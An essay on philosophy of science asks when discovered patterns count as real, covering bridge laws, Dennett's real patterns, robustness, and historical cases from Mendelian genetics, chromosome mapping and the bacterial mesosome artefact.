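# Whether links between levels of description can show that discovered structures are real

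## What it means to call a discovered structure real

Researchers in many sciences apply a method of analysis to measurements, find a grouping, a shape or a recurring pattern, and then claim that something in the world corresponds to it. This inference is often correct, but it can go wrong in several ways. For example, an astronomer who spreads a star's light into a spectrum finds dark lines, each at a wavelength where some gas has absorbed light on its way to the telescope. Some of these lines come from gas in the star's outer layers, but others come from ozone in the Earth's atmosphere, so it would be a mistake to attribute every line to the star. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, recounts that astrophysicists disregarded the ozone lines as noise until R. Elizabeth Griffin returned to the spectra in 2005 and used those lines to study how atmospheric ozone had varied during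 the twentieth century. Nobody doubted that the lines were in the recordings, but it was difficult to know what had produced them.

Here, a discovered structure is a pattern, grouping or component that a method of analysis returns, before anyone has shown what it corresponds to. An artefact is a structure that comes from the preparation, the instrument or the analysis rather than from the system under study. The astronomer's difficulty also arises with clusters in measurements of gene activity, geometrical patterns in recordings from neurons, and features in artificial neural networks. A feature is a property that researchers take a network to represent, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers its units compute for a given input). A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from those activations.

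### Levels of description and the bridges between them

A level of description is a vocabulary of parts and relations for describing a system, such as the vocabulary of molecules, cells, circuits or algorithms. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses and the steps that lead from input to output. The physical level, which Marr called hardware implementation, concerns the parts that carry out those steps. For example, a computer and a clerk with index cards do the same thing at the computational level if both put a list of names in alphabetical order. Their algorithms may differ, since one might swap neighbouring names until the order is right while the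 other sorts two halves of the list and merges them. At the physical level they have almost nothing in common.

A match at one level is therefore weak support for a claim about another. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to commentaries on an article about language models and linguistics. Several commentators had argued that a model can match human behaviour at the computational level without justifying any conclusion about the algorithm or machinery people use to process sentences. Futrell and Mahowald agree that the machinery differs, but reply that different architectures can develop similar representations, which then serve as good hypotheses about the brain. That seems right, but a hypothesis still needs something to connect it to the level it is about.

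A bridge is a stated link between items at one level of description and items at another. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the idea its classic form in 1961. On his account, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow from the other theory's laws together with bridge laws, which connect the two vocabularies. The standard example is temperature. Mechanics, applied to N molecules of a dilute gas in a volume V, yields PV = (2/3)NE, where P is the pressure and E is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. The gas law, first found by measurement, is PV = NkT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Mechanics alone cannot yield this law because it has no term for temperature. Substituting the bridge law E = (3/2)kT into the mechanical result gives the gas law. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the bridge law gives a mean energy of 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule.

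Such a bridge can be tested. If temperature in a gas is the same thing as mean molecular energy, whatever is true of one must be true of the other. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of biology Wimsatt (1981) includes comparing the levels in this way among the methods scientists use to distinguish the real from the illusory. He argues that a researcher who finds a mismatch must revise the description at one level or the other.

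Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued against Nagel that few higher-level terms have a single bridge. Putnam's example was pain, which a human and an octopus might both feel although their nervous systems differ greatly. Fodor's was money. Coins, banknotes and cheques all serve in exchange, but no physical property unites them, so a bridge law for money would need an open-ended list of physical alternatives, and such a list is not a law of physics. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Even temperature is a mild case, since the radiation inside an evacuated oven has a temperature but contains no molecules. The usual reply is to make bridges local, with one for dilute gases and another for radiation. This works, but a bridge that holds in one species or trained network may not hold in the next, so researchers who claim a discovery have to establish it again. Many bridges are also weaker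 than laws. Some are measurements and others are mathematical maps, and some philosophers argue that a map with few enough constraints could match any system to any algorithm.

### Four claims under one word

A researcher who calls a structure real may be claiming that the pattern is in the recordings, that it belongs to the system rather than the method, that the system uses it, or that it matches something outside the system. An example McAllister takes from botany helps distinguish these claims. Botanists track photosynthesis in evergreen conifers with an index computed from the light the needles reflect. The index has a daily cycle, and anyone with the data can confirm that the cycle is in the recordings. But the cycle might not belong to the tree, because a sensor that warms up in the sun could also produce one. One could check by pointing the same sensor at a grey card.

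Botanists attribute the daily cycle to pigments that the tree converts back and forth, which lets it balance photosynthesis against protection from strong light. If they are right, the tree uses the process behind the pattern. The same index also varies more slowly, over a few days. Botanists attribute this to needles holding more or less water in warm and cold spells, which changes the share of light they reflect. This slower variation also belongs to the tree, but nothing in the explanation gives the tree a use for it. The daily cycle also matches something outside the tree, because it follows the sun. A structure can match something outside without being used. For example, the rings in a trunk match past droughts, but the tree does not use them to track droughts. The reverse happens when a hiker relies on a map that doesn't match the terrain.

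Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Suppose a probe predicts from a language model's activations, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. This shows that the answer can be recovered from the activations, but the probe may have learned to combine cues that the model keeps separate. Even if the model represents the distinction, it may not use it when producing a verb. If it does use it, the distinction may follow a cue such as a final "s" rather than grammatical number, and so misclassify a word like "mathematics". To find out whether the model uses the distinction, researchers use intervention, which means changing one part of a system and observing what follows. Futrell and Mahowald, who hold that language models do represent hierarchical sentence structure, cite interventions as well as probes and behavioural tests.

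### Patterns as shorter descriptions

Philosophers have proposed several general criteria for what is real, and these do not all apply to the same claim. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs exist, given that brain scientists might never find anything in the head that looks like a belief. He approached the question with a program that printed frames of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame showed a row of black squares, which he called bar code. The program then switched the colour of randomly chosen dots, about 1 per cent in the cleanest frame and half in the worst.

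Dennett's test is based on how many bits it takes to send someone an exact copy of a frame. The bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. If the dots follow a regularity, a shorter message can state the rule and then list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description much shorter than the series itself can reproduce it.

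If a fraction p of 1,000 dots departs from the rule at random, the exceptions could fall in about 2^(1,000 × H(p)) ways, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). Specifying the actual arrangement therefore takes about 1,000 × H(p) bits.

| Share of dots reversed | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on the 1,000-bit map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 919 |
| 10% | 469 | 531 |
| 25% | 811 | 189 |
| 33% | 915 | 85 |
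| 50% | 1,000 | none |

The rule takes a few more bits, so at 50 per cent noise the supposedly shorter description is slightly longer than the bit map. Dennett describes the exceptions by listing their positions, but one position among 1,000 takes about ten bits, so 250 of them would take about 2,500, more than the bit map itself. At 25 per cent noise, the pattern can be described in fewer bits than the bit map only because a better code exists. Ordinary image files also compress less as noise increases. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse made six checkerboard images of 65 kilobytes each with more and more noise, and according to the figures on the website Geometry Matters they compressed to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

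No general procedure can find the shortest description of a given series. In practice, people compare the candidates they have thought of by adding the length of each rule to the number of bits needed to correct its errors. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, applies this method to the string 0110111001101110. In his simplified count, each error adds one bit. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits for the rule and 10 for the errors, repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 and 2, and writing out the string takes 16. The second description is the shortest of the three, at 10 bits. Repeating "01101110" twice would reproduce the string without error and take only 8 bits, but it was not among the candidates. Such a comparison ranks only the descriptions considered and does not reveal when a better one is missing.

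Several patterns in the same data can also pass the test at once. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the bar code pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown's rule is more complicated but makes fewer errors. Both make money, and Dennett sees no reason to say that either must be wrong. The choice between the rules depends on how costly errors are and how much calculation the bettor can do. Gładziejewski likewise holds that whether a rule shortens the description is a mathematical fact, while the choice among rules that do so depends on the user's goals and limits.

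Fodor, as Dennett presents him, wanted more than this. He thought beliefs were real only if the pattern people use to predict one another also appeared, with less noise, among structures in the brain, as the clean bar code does in the program that produces the frames. Dennett answers that order in behaviour can be the combined effect of very many small processes, none of which has that order. Birds' wings conform to principles of aerodynamics that no part of the bird represents. In the terms used above, Fodor required the system to contain and use the pattern, while Dennett required only that the pattern be present in what the system does, and compression cannot settle which of them is right.

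Compression also cannot distinguish structure in a system from structure added by the instrument that records it. A scanner with a dead sensor leaves the same dark stripe down every page, and the stripe compresses as well as anything the author wrote. To catch such cases, researchers use a null test, in which they run the method on material known to lack the structure, here a blank sheet, and see whether the structure appears anyway. They can also score a method's output against ground truth, which is knowledge of what is in the system. Dennett had ground truth about his frames because he wrote the program. But knowing what produced a frame does not guarantee that a method can recover it. Dennett knew that the bar-code program had produced his worst frame, but with half the dots reversed, the frame held no trace of the bar code, and no method could have recovered it from the dots.

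### Is any pattern not real?

James Ladyman and Don Ross tightened Dennett's idea in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). As structural realists, they hold that science is right about the world's structure, not about a stock of individual things. They wanted to avoid two results that Dennett seemed to allow: an explosion in the number of real patterns, and a reality that varies with an observer's tolerance for noise. On their definition, which McAllister quotes, a real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about data beyond those in which someone found it. It must have an encoding shorter than the bit map. It must also be indispensable, meaning that no physically possible device could make the same predictions by computing with another real pattern of lower logical depth (roughly, one that takes less computation to unfold).

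McAllister has two objections to the indispensability clause. First, the phrase "physically possible device" brings in current physics, although the definition was supposed to establish what the world contains before relying on any theory about it. Second, as he reads it, the clause allows at most one real pattern in any data set, and Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. Oceanographers find several in measurements of sea height. The surface is about twenty kilometres farther from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly spread in the crust and mantle, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. The second objection may rest on too strict a reading of the clause. Nobody could predict the difference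 at Panama from the Earth's rotation, so each of these patterns has some claim to be indispensable.

McAllister's larger argument also applies to Dennett. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder. He argues that projectibility cannot identify the real patterns, because every pattern reappears in new data with some level of noise. A pattern that "fails" has only reappeared with more noise than before, and any cut-off for noise is a convention. He argues that compression cannot identify them either. If a cause keeps producing its pattern while the other causes change in suitable ways, a spurious pattern will compress the new data better than the pattern that has a cause. He concludes that no criterion separates real patterns from the rest. In his view, the world produces the whole of the data and must therefore produce every additive part of them, so if any pattern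 is real, all are.

The last step looks doubtful. If an analyst subtracts the digits of pi from the sea heights, the digits and the remainder still add up to the heights exactly. This does not show that something in the ocean produced pi, because the analyst only subtracted the digits and then added them back. A sum can have a cause even if the numbers it is split into do not each have a cause of their own. The complaint that cut-offs are conventional also does not apply to one of them, which is whether a pattern does better than chance. An arbitrary pattern of black and white dots will disagree with unrelated data on about half of the dots, and at that error rate the saving in the table above is zero. A pattern that keeps doing better than chance on fresh data has therefore passed a test that arbitrary patterns fail.

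McAllister's argument about changing the surrounding causes is harder to answer, and Dennett's worst frame supports it by showing that a cause can be at work where nothing compresses. Failure to compress is therefore poor evidence that there is nothing to find. McAllister is also right that patterns commonly dismissed as noise have causes. The cause of the dark stripe is in the scanner, and the cause of the ozone lines is in the air. The useful question about such patterns is what they are patterns of.

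### Access by several routes, and manipulation

Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, starts from how scientists decide whether a result is real or an artefact. His criterion is robustness, which means that people can detect, measure, derive or produce a thing in a variety of independent ways. He argues that robustness makes error less likely, though it does not rule it out. If three methods each go wrong one time in five, and their failures are independent, all three go wrong together in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of cases, or 0.8 per cent. By contrast, a single chain of reasoning becomes less reliable with each added step, so ten steps that are each 95 per cent reliable reach a sound conclusion only about 60 per cent of the time. Wimsatt also argues from the concept of an object. Objects have many properties, and different properties generally need different procedures to measure them,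 so an object is the kind of thing people can detect in more than one way. People use the same test to detect a mirage when they find that they can see it but cannot touch it.

Agreement between methods is evidence that a structure is real only to the extent that the methods are independent, meaning that their likely errors have different causes. If a single shared fault misleads all the methods in one case out of ten, the chance that they all err together is at least one in ten, however many methods there are. Wimsatt concedes that such faults often stay hidden. In his example, the designers of newer intelligence tests kept questions partly because the results agreed with those of older tests, so agreement between the old and new tests gave no further support to either. Philosophers have debated how strongly agreement between methods supports a claim, using the mesosome, a supposed bacterial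 organelle, as their test case.

Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that physicists have the best reason to believe in electrons when they stop testing whether electrons exist and start using them as tools. Someone who builds a device that fires electrons at a target to learn about something else relies on the electrons' causal powers, and the device would not keep working if nothing had those powers. The argument is attractive for discovered structures because it draws on interventions as well as recordings. A researcher who changes a structure and gets the predicted change in the system's behavior has evidence that the system uses the structure, which compression alone cannot provide.

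Wimsatt regards Hacking's criterion as related to his own, robustness, but narrower. Hacking's criterion covers only entities, while robustness also covers properties, relations and propositions. Hacking's also counts only experimental manipulation as evidence, while robustness admits plain observation and mathematical derivation too. Astronomers cannot manipulate stars, but it would be odd to doubt that stars exist for that reason. A more serious worry is that people can successfully manipulate something while describing it falsely. Many early nineteenth-century engineers improved their engines while wrongly believing that the heat they moved from boiler to condenser was a fluid, caloric. Such success supports the claim that something is there and makes a difference, but it gives less support to the experimenter's description of it.

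### Asking only for usefulness

An instrumentalist asks only whether a description is useful, above all for prediction, and sets aside whether the structure it describes is real. Dennett's paper contains an example that suits this view. Two of his critics disagreed about whether centres of gravity are real or useful fictions. Dennett then defined his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. This point is as precise and as abstract as a centre of gravity. For an instrumentalist, the only relevant difference is that nobody needs the lost sock center, whereas engineers need centres of gravity.

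There is some sign of this attitude in machine learning. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) classified five papers on neural network representations by their philosophical commitments. Culcu judged that three treat learned structures as constructions for a purpose and that none treat them as discoveries about an independent world. The sample was very small, had only one coder, and leaned towards general discussions of interpretability, so it is weak evidence about researchers who report particular features in particular models.

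If usefulness is the standard, a description can meet it under the conditions so far and fail under new ones. An astronomer who wants clean spectra of stars can subtract the ozone lines without caring where they come from, and the correction will work at the same observatory for years. Applied to data from a telescope in orbit, it would subtract lines that are not there. Someone who knew that the lines came from the air could have predicted this before the launch. The instrumentalist may answer that "the lines come from the air" is a more useful description because it covers more conditions. That is a fair answer, but the instrumentalist still needs the same evidence as the realist, either observations from another altitude or a measurement of ozone that does not use starlight.

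## Genes: from breeding ratios to DNA

Researchers inferred the gene from counts of offspring decades before anyone knew what it was made of. Gregor Mendel, who presented his work on peas in 1865, crossed plants from a line with round seeds with plants from a line with wrinkled seeds. All the resulting seeds were round. He grew these seeds into plants, let the plants fertilise themselves, and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones among their offspring, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant has two factors for seed shape, one from each parent, and passes one of them at random to each egg or pollen grain. A seed is wrinkled only if both its factors are for wrinkled seeds, which happens in a quarter of cases (1/2 × 1/2).

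This explanation implies that a third of the round seeds have two round factors and so give only round offspring. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds, and 193 of them, or 34 per cent, gave only round seeds. If all the round seeds had bred alike, he would have had to give up the idea of paired factors.

The ratio supports the claim that inherited alternatives come in pairs and separate again intact. *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity* (1915), a textbook by Thomas Hunt Morgan's group of fruit-fly geneticists, says that the two parents' units separate in the offspring's germ cells "without having had any influence on each other". But the ratio does not imply that the units are particles. Any process that draws one of two alternatives from each parent with equal probability gives 3 to 1, even if the alternatives are two states of a whole cell.

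The ratio also doesn't explain how a plant makes a round seed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* gives an example in which Morgan's collaborators crossed red-eyed female flies with purple-eyed males, and all the offspring had red eyes. A geneticist can explain this knowing only that each offspring received one copy of the gene from each parent and that one normal copy is enough for red eyes. The philosopher Kenneth Waters calls the underlying idea the difference principle: a difference in a classical gene causes a uniform difference in a trait, given a particular genetic background and environment. The gene for purple eyes is whatever differs between the purple-eyed and red-eyed flies.

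In his Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine*, Morgan (1934) remarked that geneticists did not agree whether genes were real or purely fictitious. He added that this made no difference to breeding experiments, because a hypothetical unit and a material particle would give the same results. In either case, he could by then say which chromosome the unit belonged to. Morgan was right about breeding experiments alone, but to decide what the unit was, geneticists had to connect the crosses to something they could observe in another way.

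### Distances from crosses

Under Mendel's rules, factors for different traits pass to the offspring independently, but geneticists soon found pairs of factors that tended to stay together. Morgan proposed in 1911 that such factors lie on the same chromosome, one of the threads visible in a dividing cell. Chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent, and he suggested that the two chromosomes in a pair exchange segments when eggs or sperm form, which geneticists call crossing over. The farther apart two factors lie, the more often an exchange should fall between them and separate them.

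Alfred Sturtevant, then an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, saw that he could map the factors from these frequencies. In *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913), he treated the percentage of flies with a new combination of two factors as the distance between those factors. If three factors lie on a line, the largest distance should equal the sum of the other two. The figures below concern factors for eye colour (CO and P) and wing shape (R and M). C and O never separated in his crosses, so he gave them a single position.

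| Pair of factors | Flies with a new combination | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| CO and P | 471 of 1,584 | 29.7 |
| P and R | 17 of 573 | 3.0 |
| CO and R | 2,062 of 6,116 | 33.7 |
| P and M | 109 of 405 | 26.9 |
| CO and M | 406 of 898 | 45.2 |

If P lies between CO and R, the distance from CO to R should be 29.7 + 3.0 = 32.7. If R lies between CO and P, it should be 29.7 − 3.0 = 26.7. Sturtevant observed 33.7, close to the first prediction. A value of 15 would not have fitted any order of the three on a line. Four distances fix five positions on a line, and five positions form ten pairs, so the other six distances can test whether the arrangement is linear. The map in *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity*, with many more factors, puts the first two intervals at 31.5 and 3.1.

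Over longer stretches, the distances did not add up. From CO to M the sum is 29.7 + 26.9 = 56.6, but Sturtevant observed only 45.2. He attributed the shortfall to double crossing over. When one exchange falls between CO and P and another between P and M, the second restores the original combination of the outer factors. Each such fly counts once in each short interval but not at all in the long one, so a shortfall of 11.4 points implies double exchanges in 5.7 per cent of flies. If exchanges in the two intervals were independent, double exchanges would occur in about 8.0 per cent of flies (0.297 × 0.269), so one exchange seems to make another nearby less likely.

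This correction could look like an excuse. William Castle, who had proposed a three-dimensional arrangement of genes, disputed the linear map in *Are Genes Linear or Non-Linear in Arrangement?* (1919). If M lay off to one side, the direct distance from CO to M would also be shorter than the route through P. Morgan, Sturtevant and Bridges replied in *The evidence for the linear order of the genes* (1920) that they could build up a map of a whole chromosome from distances so short that no double exchanges appeared. This is a good reply, because over such distances the line has to fit without the correction. But the map was still a summary of crosses, and it could predict recombination without the genes lying along a line in space.

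### Matching the map to chromosomes

Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton had each proposed in 1902 that chromosomes carry the hereditary factors. The main argument was that chromosomes, like the factors Mendel proposed, come in pairs, and each egg or sperm receives one of each pair. The history *The Drosophila Group* recounts that Morgan opposed the theory at first. The English geneticist William Bateson conceded that it had some merit only in 1921, after visiting Morgan's laboratory. Their caution was reasonable, since two things can behave in the same way without one being part of the other.

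Calvin Bridges, a member of Morgan's group, found a sharper test in flies that did not inherit eye color as expected. The test used the white-eye mutation, whose discovery in 1910 began the work that won Morgan the prize, according to *Thomas Hunt Morgan and his legacy* (Lewis, 1998). If the gene is on the X chromosome, a white-eyed mother and a red-eyed father should have red-eyed daughters, who receive a normal X from the father, and white-eyed sons, who receive their only X from the mother. About one fly in 2,000 had the opposite eye color for its sex. Bridges supposed that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes failed to separate, leaving an egg with either two or none. A white-eyed daughter would then have two X chromosomes from her mother and a Y from her father, whereas a normal female has no Y.

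Bridges looked at the cells of these daughters under a microscope and found the extra Y. In 1916 he published the result as proof of the chromosome theory. Finding ordinary chromosomes would have refuted his explanation. The test is convincing because he predicted an abnormality in particular flies from their eye colour, and errors in counting chromosomes and judging eye colour are unlikely to have the same cause. However, it tied a gene only to a whole chromosome, and did not show that the order of genes on Sturtevant's map was their physical order along the chromosome.

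To show that, someone had to see chromosomes exchange segments. Coe and Kass (2005), in *Proof of physical exchange of genes on the chromosomes*, explain why this took twenty years after Morgan suggested it. The two chromosomes of a pair normally look identical, so an exchange between them makes no visible difference. Researchers needed a pair whose chromosomes differed visibly from each other at two points, with known genes in the region.

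Creighton and McClintock (1931), in *A Correlation of Cytological and Genetical Crossing-over in Zea mays*, found such a pair in maize. One copy of chromosome 9 had a conspicuous knob at one end and a piece of chromosome 8 attached at the other, while its partner had neither mark. A gene for kernel colour and a gene for starch type lay between the marks. The marked chromosome carried the versions for coloured and waxy kernels, and its partner carried those for colourless and starchy ones. If new combinations of genes arise because chromosomes exchange segments, an exchange between the two genes should also separate the marks.

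Two plants grew from colourless, waxy kernels, which in this cross could arise only from an exchange between the two genes. Both had the piece of chromosome 8 but not the knob. A third plant, from a coloured, starchy kernel, had the opposite exchange and carried the knob but not the piece. Finding recombined genes on chromosomes with both marks, or neither, would have counted against the theory. But the ear had few kernels, and these three were the only plants in which the exchange between the genes was certain and both marks were checked.

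Other geneticists complained about the small numbers. Curt Stern had published a parallel experiment in flies, with much larger numbers, in 1931, but Creighton and McClintock also responded with more data from maize. *The Correlation of Cytological and Genetical Crossing-over in Zea mays. A Corroboration* (1935) covers 261 plants and four genes between the marks. In 108 plants the genes had undergone a single exchange, and in 101 of these the chromosome had just one of the two marks. Of the 152 plants with no exchange between the genes, only 23 had a single mark. Creighton and McClintock attribute the seven exceptions among the 108 to a second exchange, between the last gene and the attached piece. That is plausible, since exchanges had occurred in that interval at a rate of 13.7 per cent in other crosses.

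The salivary glands of fly larvae allowed a finer comparison. Their cells copy each chromosome about a thousand times without dividing, and the copies lie side by side, so the denser parts form visible bands. In the 1930s Theophilus Painter and Bridges compared the order of these bands with the order of genes on the map. In flies whose crosses indicated that a run of genes was reversed, the corresponding bands were reversed too. If the orders had differed, the map would have been only a way to summarize breeding results. The spacing matched less well because exchanges are more frequent in some parts of a chromosome than in others, so Sturtevant's percentages were poor measures of physical length, though his order was correct.

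The bands also gave reason for caution about genes mapped by breeding. Breeders had mapped Bar, a mutation that narrows the fly's eye, as an ordinary gene at a single position. In 1936 Bridges saw under the microscope that flies with Bar had an extra copy of a short run of bands, so what behaved as a unit in crosses was a duplicated segment of the chromosome.

### The material

Chromosomes contain both protein and DNA, and many biologists expected genes to be made of protein, which seemed more varied than DNA. Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty investigated the question in 1944 using the bacterium that causes pneumonia. One strain forms a smooth capsule, and another has lost the ability to make one. Live bacteria of the second strain could acquire the capsule from the remains of dead bacteria of the first, and their descendants kept it. Avery's group purified the substance that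 caused this change. It remained active after treatment with enzymes that digest protein or RNA, but preparations that break down DNA destroyed its activity. Its ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus also roughly matched that of DNA.

If the protein-digesting enzymes had stopped the transformation, the case for DNA would have failed. Critics replied that a trace of protein might have survived purification, and in 1944 the enzyme that digests DNA was available only in crude form. McCarty and Avery answered part of this objection two years later with a purified enzyme. The experiment still concerned only one trait of one bacterium, and many geneticists doubted that bacteria had genes like those of flies. But Avery's group had intervened, adding a substance to living cells and changing what those cells passed on, whereas the maize and fly experiments had tracked exchanges that occurred on their own.

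In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA is a double helix, a structure that suggested how such a substance could be copied. DNA has two chains of units called nucleotides, and each kind of nucleotide pairs with only one other kind, so either chain can serve as a template for a new partner. Cells also use DNA as a template for RNA, and many RNA molecules specify the order of amino acids in a protein. A change in a gene's nucleotides can therefore change a protein and, through it, a visible trait. Biologists have since identified the mutations that Morgan's group studied, including purple, as differences in nucleotide sequence.

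### One unit becomes several

By this time most geneticists thought of genes as beads on a string. They assumed that each bead did one job, mutated as a whole, and stayed intact during crossing over. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer found that the units of function, mutation and recombination are stretches of DNA of different sizes.

Benzer studied mutants of a virus that infects bacteria. The mutants grew in one strain of bacteria but not in a second, while the normal virus grew in both. He infected the first strain with two different mutants at once and spread their offspring on the second, where only viruses in which an exchange between the two had restored the normal sequence could multiply. He could detect a single such virus among many millions. Two mutants of the same gene often gave a normal virus, which should never have happened if genes were indivisible beads.

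Benzer tested whether two mutations affected the same gene by infecting the second strain with both mutants together. If each supplied the product that the other lacked, the viruses multiplied, and he assigned the mutations to different units of function, which he called cistrons. His mutants fell into two cistrons, in which he eventually mapped more than 300 mutation sites. He estimated that the smallest unit of recombination was no longer than about two nucleotide pairs, while a cistron had to be hundreds of pairs long.

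Sturtevant had given C and O the same position because they never separated in the flies he counted. Much larger counts in the 1950s revealed rare exchanges within that gene too. Under his rule, whether two factors counted as one gene depended on how many offspring a researcher could examine, so the gene seemed indivisible partly because the method's resolution was limited. This correction did not change the order or location of genes, and Benzer's finer-scale map was also a line.

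Later work on DNA also showed that the cistron is not a neat physical segment. Animal and plant cells usually cut stretches called introns out of the RNA before using it, and can join the remaining parts in several ways to make different proteins. Some genes overlap, others lie inside the introns of other genes, and some have an RNA as their final product. After large surveys of the human genome, Mark Gerstein and colleagues proposed in 2007 to define a gene as the union of the sequences that encode a coherent set of possibly overlapping products. That definition excludes the sequences that control when a gene is active, although mutations in them can have effects as large as mutations in the coding sequence.

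Some families inherit an extra digit on the thumb side of the hand as a dominant trait, and geneticists can map the cause to one place by Sturtevant's method. In several such families the cause is a single changed nucleotide in a control sequence inside an intron of a gene called *LMBR1*. This sequence controls *Sonic hedgehog* rather than *LMBR1*. *Sonic hedgehog* lies about a million nucleotides away and helps to pattern the limb. The family's gene for extra digits therefore has a definite location and effect, but it is not the coding sequence of either gene.

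### Reduction or something weaker

Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s over whether molecular biology reduced classical genetics, in Nagel's sense of deriving its laws using bridge laws. Kenneth Schaffner claimed in 1969 that it was doing so, at least for a corrected version of the classical theory. David Hull replied that the terms of the two theories had no suitable connection. The classical term "dominant", for example, has no single molecular translation. A mutation may be dominant because it yields too much of a protein, because the altered protein interferes with the normal one, or because a single normal copy does not make enough.

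According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Rosenberg made a stronger version of this objection. The pathway to red eye pigment in flies begins at many molecular genes and runs through several branches. Rosenberg concluded that a molecular description of the gene for red eyes would be "too intricate to be of any practical explanatory upshot".

Philip Kitcher argued that even a successful derivation would often explain nothing further. In *1953 and All That. A Tale of Two Sciences* (1984), he considers why genes on different chromosomes pass to offspring independently. They do so because chromosomes pair up, line up and separate, and each pair separates independently of the others. Anything that paired and separated this way would give the same ratios, whatever it was made of, so listing the molecules involved would add detail but hide the reason. Kitcher did not deny that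 genes consist of DNA. In an earlier paper, *Genes* (1982), he held that molecular biology describes the genetic material without singling out one set of segments as the genes.

Waters answered in 1990 that these objections misdescribe the classical gene. Morgan's group never had a gene for red eyes in Rosenberg's sense. They knew that dozens of genes affect eye colour and that a single gene can affect several traits, so classical genetics already included many-to-many relations between genes and traits. They followed differences between flies, such as purple versus normal eyes, and that difference has a molecular counterpart. The purple gene encodes an enzyme that flies need to make their red pigment, and a change in the gene's sequence disrupts that enzyme. Waters also argued that molecular biology improves classical explanations by showing how such differences arise and have their effects.

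Waters seems right about Rosenberg's example, since classical geneticists did not claim that their theory traced the whole pathway. Kitcher seems right about independent inheritance, though his argument is weaker for crossing over, because Benzer's results are hard to explain unless exchanges can occur between neighbouring nucleotides. Both regard the classical gene as real. Kitcher thinks biologists can say this without a molecular definition, because the gene is part of chromosomes whose movements explain the ratios, while Waters identifies it with a difference in DNA that causes a difference in the organism.

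Both positions allow a structure to be real at one level without corresponding one-to-one to a structure at the next. Purple corresponds to a changed enzyme gene, Bar to a repeated segment, and the extra digits to a distant control sequence. The three share no molecular structure that would define "gene". But in each case researchers can say which stretch of DNA makes the difference, and they can test that claim by changing the stretch.

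## The mesosome: a bacterial structure later judged an artefact

The mesosome was a pocket of folded membrane that microbiologists described inside many bacteria from the 1950s to the 1970s. By the mid-1980s most had concluded that it is absent from healthy living cells and forms when researchers prepare cells for the electron microscope. Like the geneticists who had checked crosses against chromosomes, microbiologists thought they had several kinds of evidence, but most of theirs came from cells that had gone through similar chemical treatment.

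### What electron microscopists saw

An electron microscope resolves much finer detail than a light microscope, but its beam travels through a vacuum, where an untreated cell would dry out. Researchers therefore preserved cells with a chemical (fixation), replaced their water with alcohol or acetone (dehydration), set them in resin and cut them into very thin slices. They stained the slices with heavy metals, which scatter electrons and so show up dark.

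In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier saw dense "peripheral bodies" in slices of *Bacillus cereus*. The bodies lay close to the new wall that forms across a dividing cell, so they suggested that the bodies helped to build the wall. Better pictures showed that the bodies consisted of membrane attached to the cell membrane, and Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960. A typical mesosome looked like a bag on a stalk, with small tubes or bubbles inside.

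Microbiologists went on to propose that mesosomes produced energy, copied and separated DNA, secreted proteins, fixed nitrogen or helped form spores. *Mesosomes in Escherichia coli* (Pontefract, Bergeron and Thatcher, 1969) described mesosomes that linked the membrane to the region containing the DNA, and suggested that two of them, one at each end of the cell, divided this region between the daughter cells. *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (Higgins and Daneo-Moore, 1974) reported that researchers had inferred most of these functions from the number and position of the mesosomes. Nobody had found an enzyme or other substance that occurred only in mesosomes, so it was hard to purify them and test what they did.

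The evidence that mesosomes existed looked more varied. Pate and Ordal (1967), in *The Fine Structure of Chondrococcus columnaris*, described them in a bacterium fixed either with osmium tetroxide alone or with glutaraldehyde followed by osmium. Popkin, Theodore and Cole (1971), in *Electron Microscopy During Release and Purification of Mesosomal Vesicles and Protoplast Membranes*, measured the mesosomal bubbles in sliced *Staphylococcus aureus* at 35 to 50 nanometres across. When they dissolved the cell walls with an enzyme, bubbles of the same size came out. The match in size is weaker support than it seems, because removing the wall also disturbs the membrane, which may form bubbles of a similar size whatever disturbs it.

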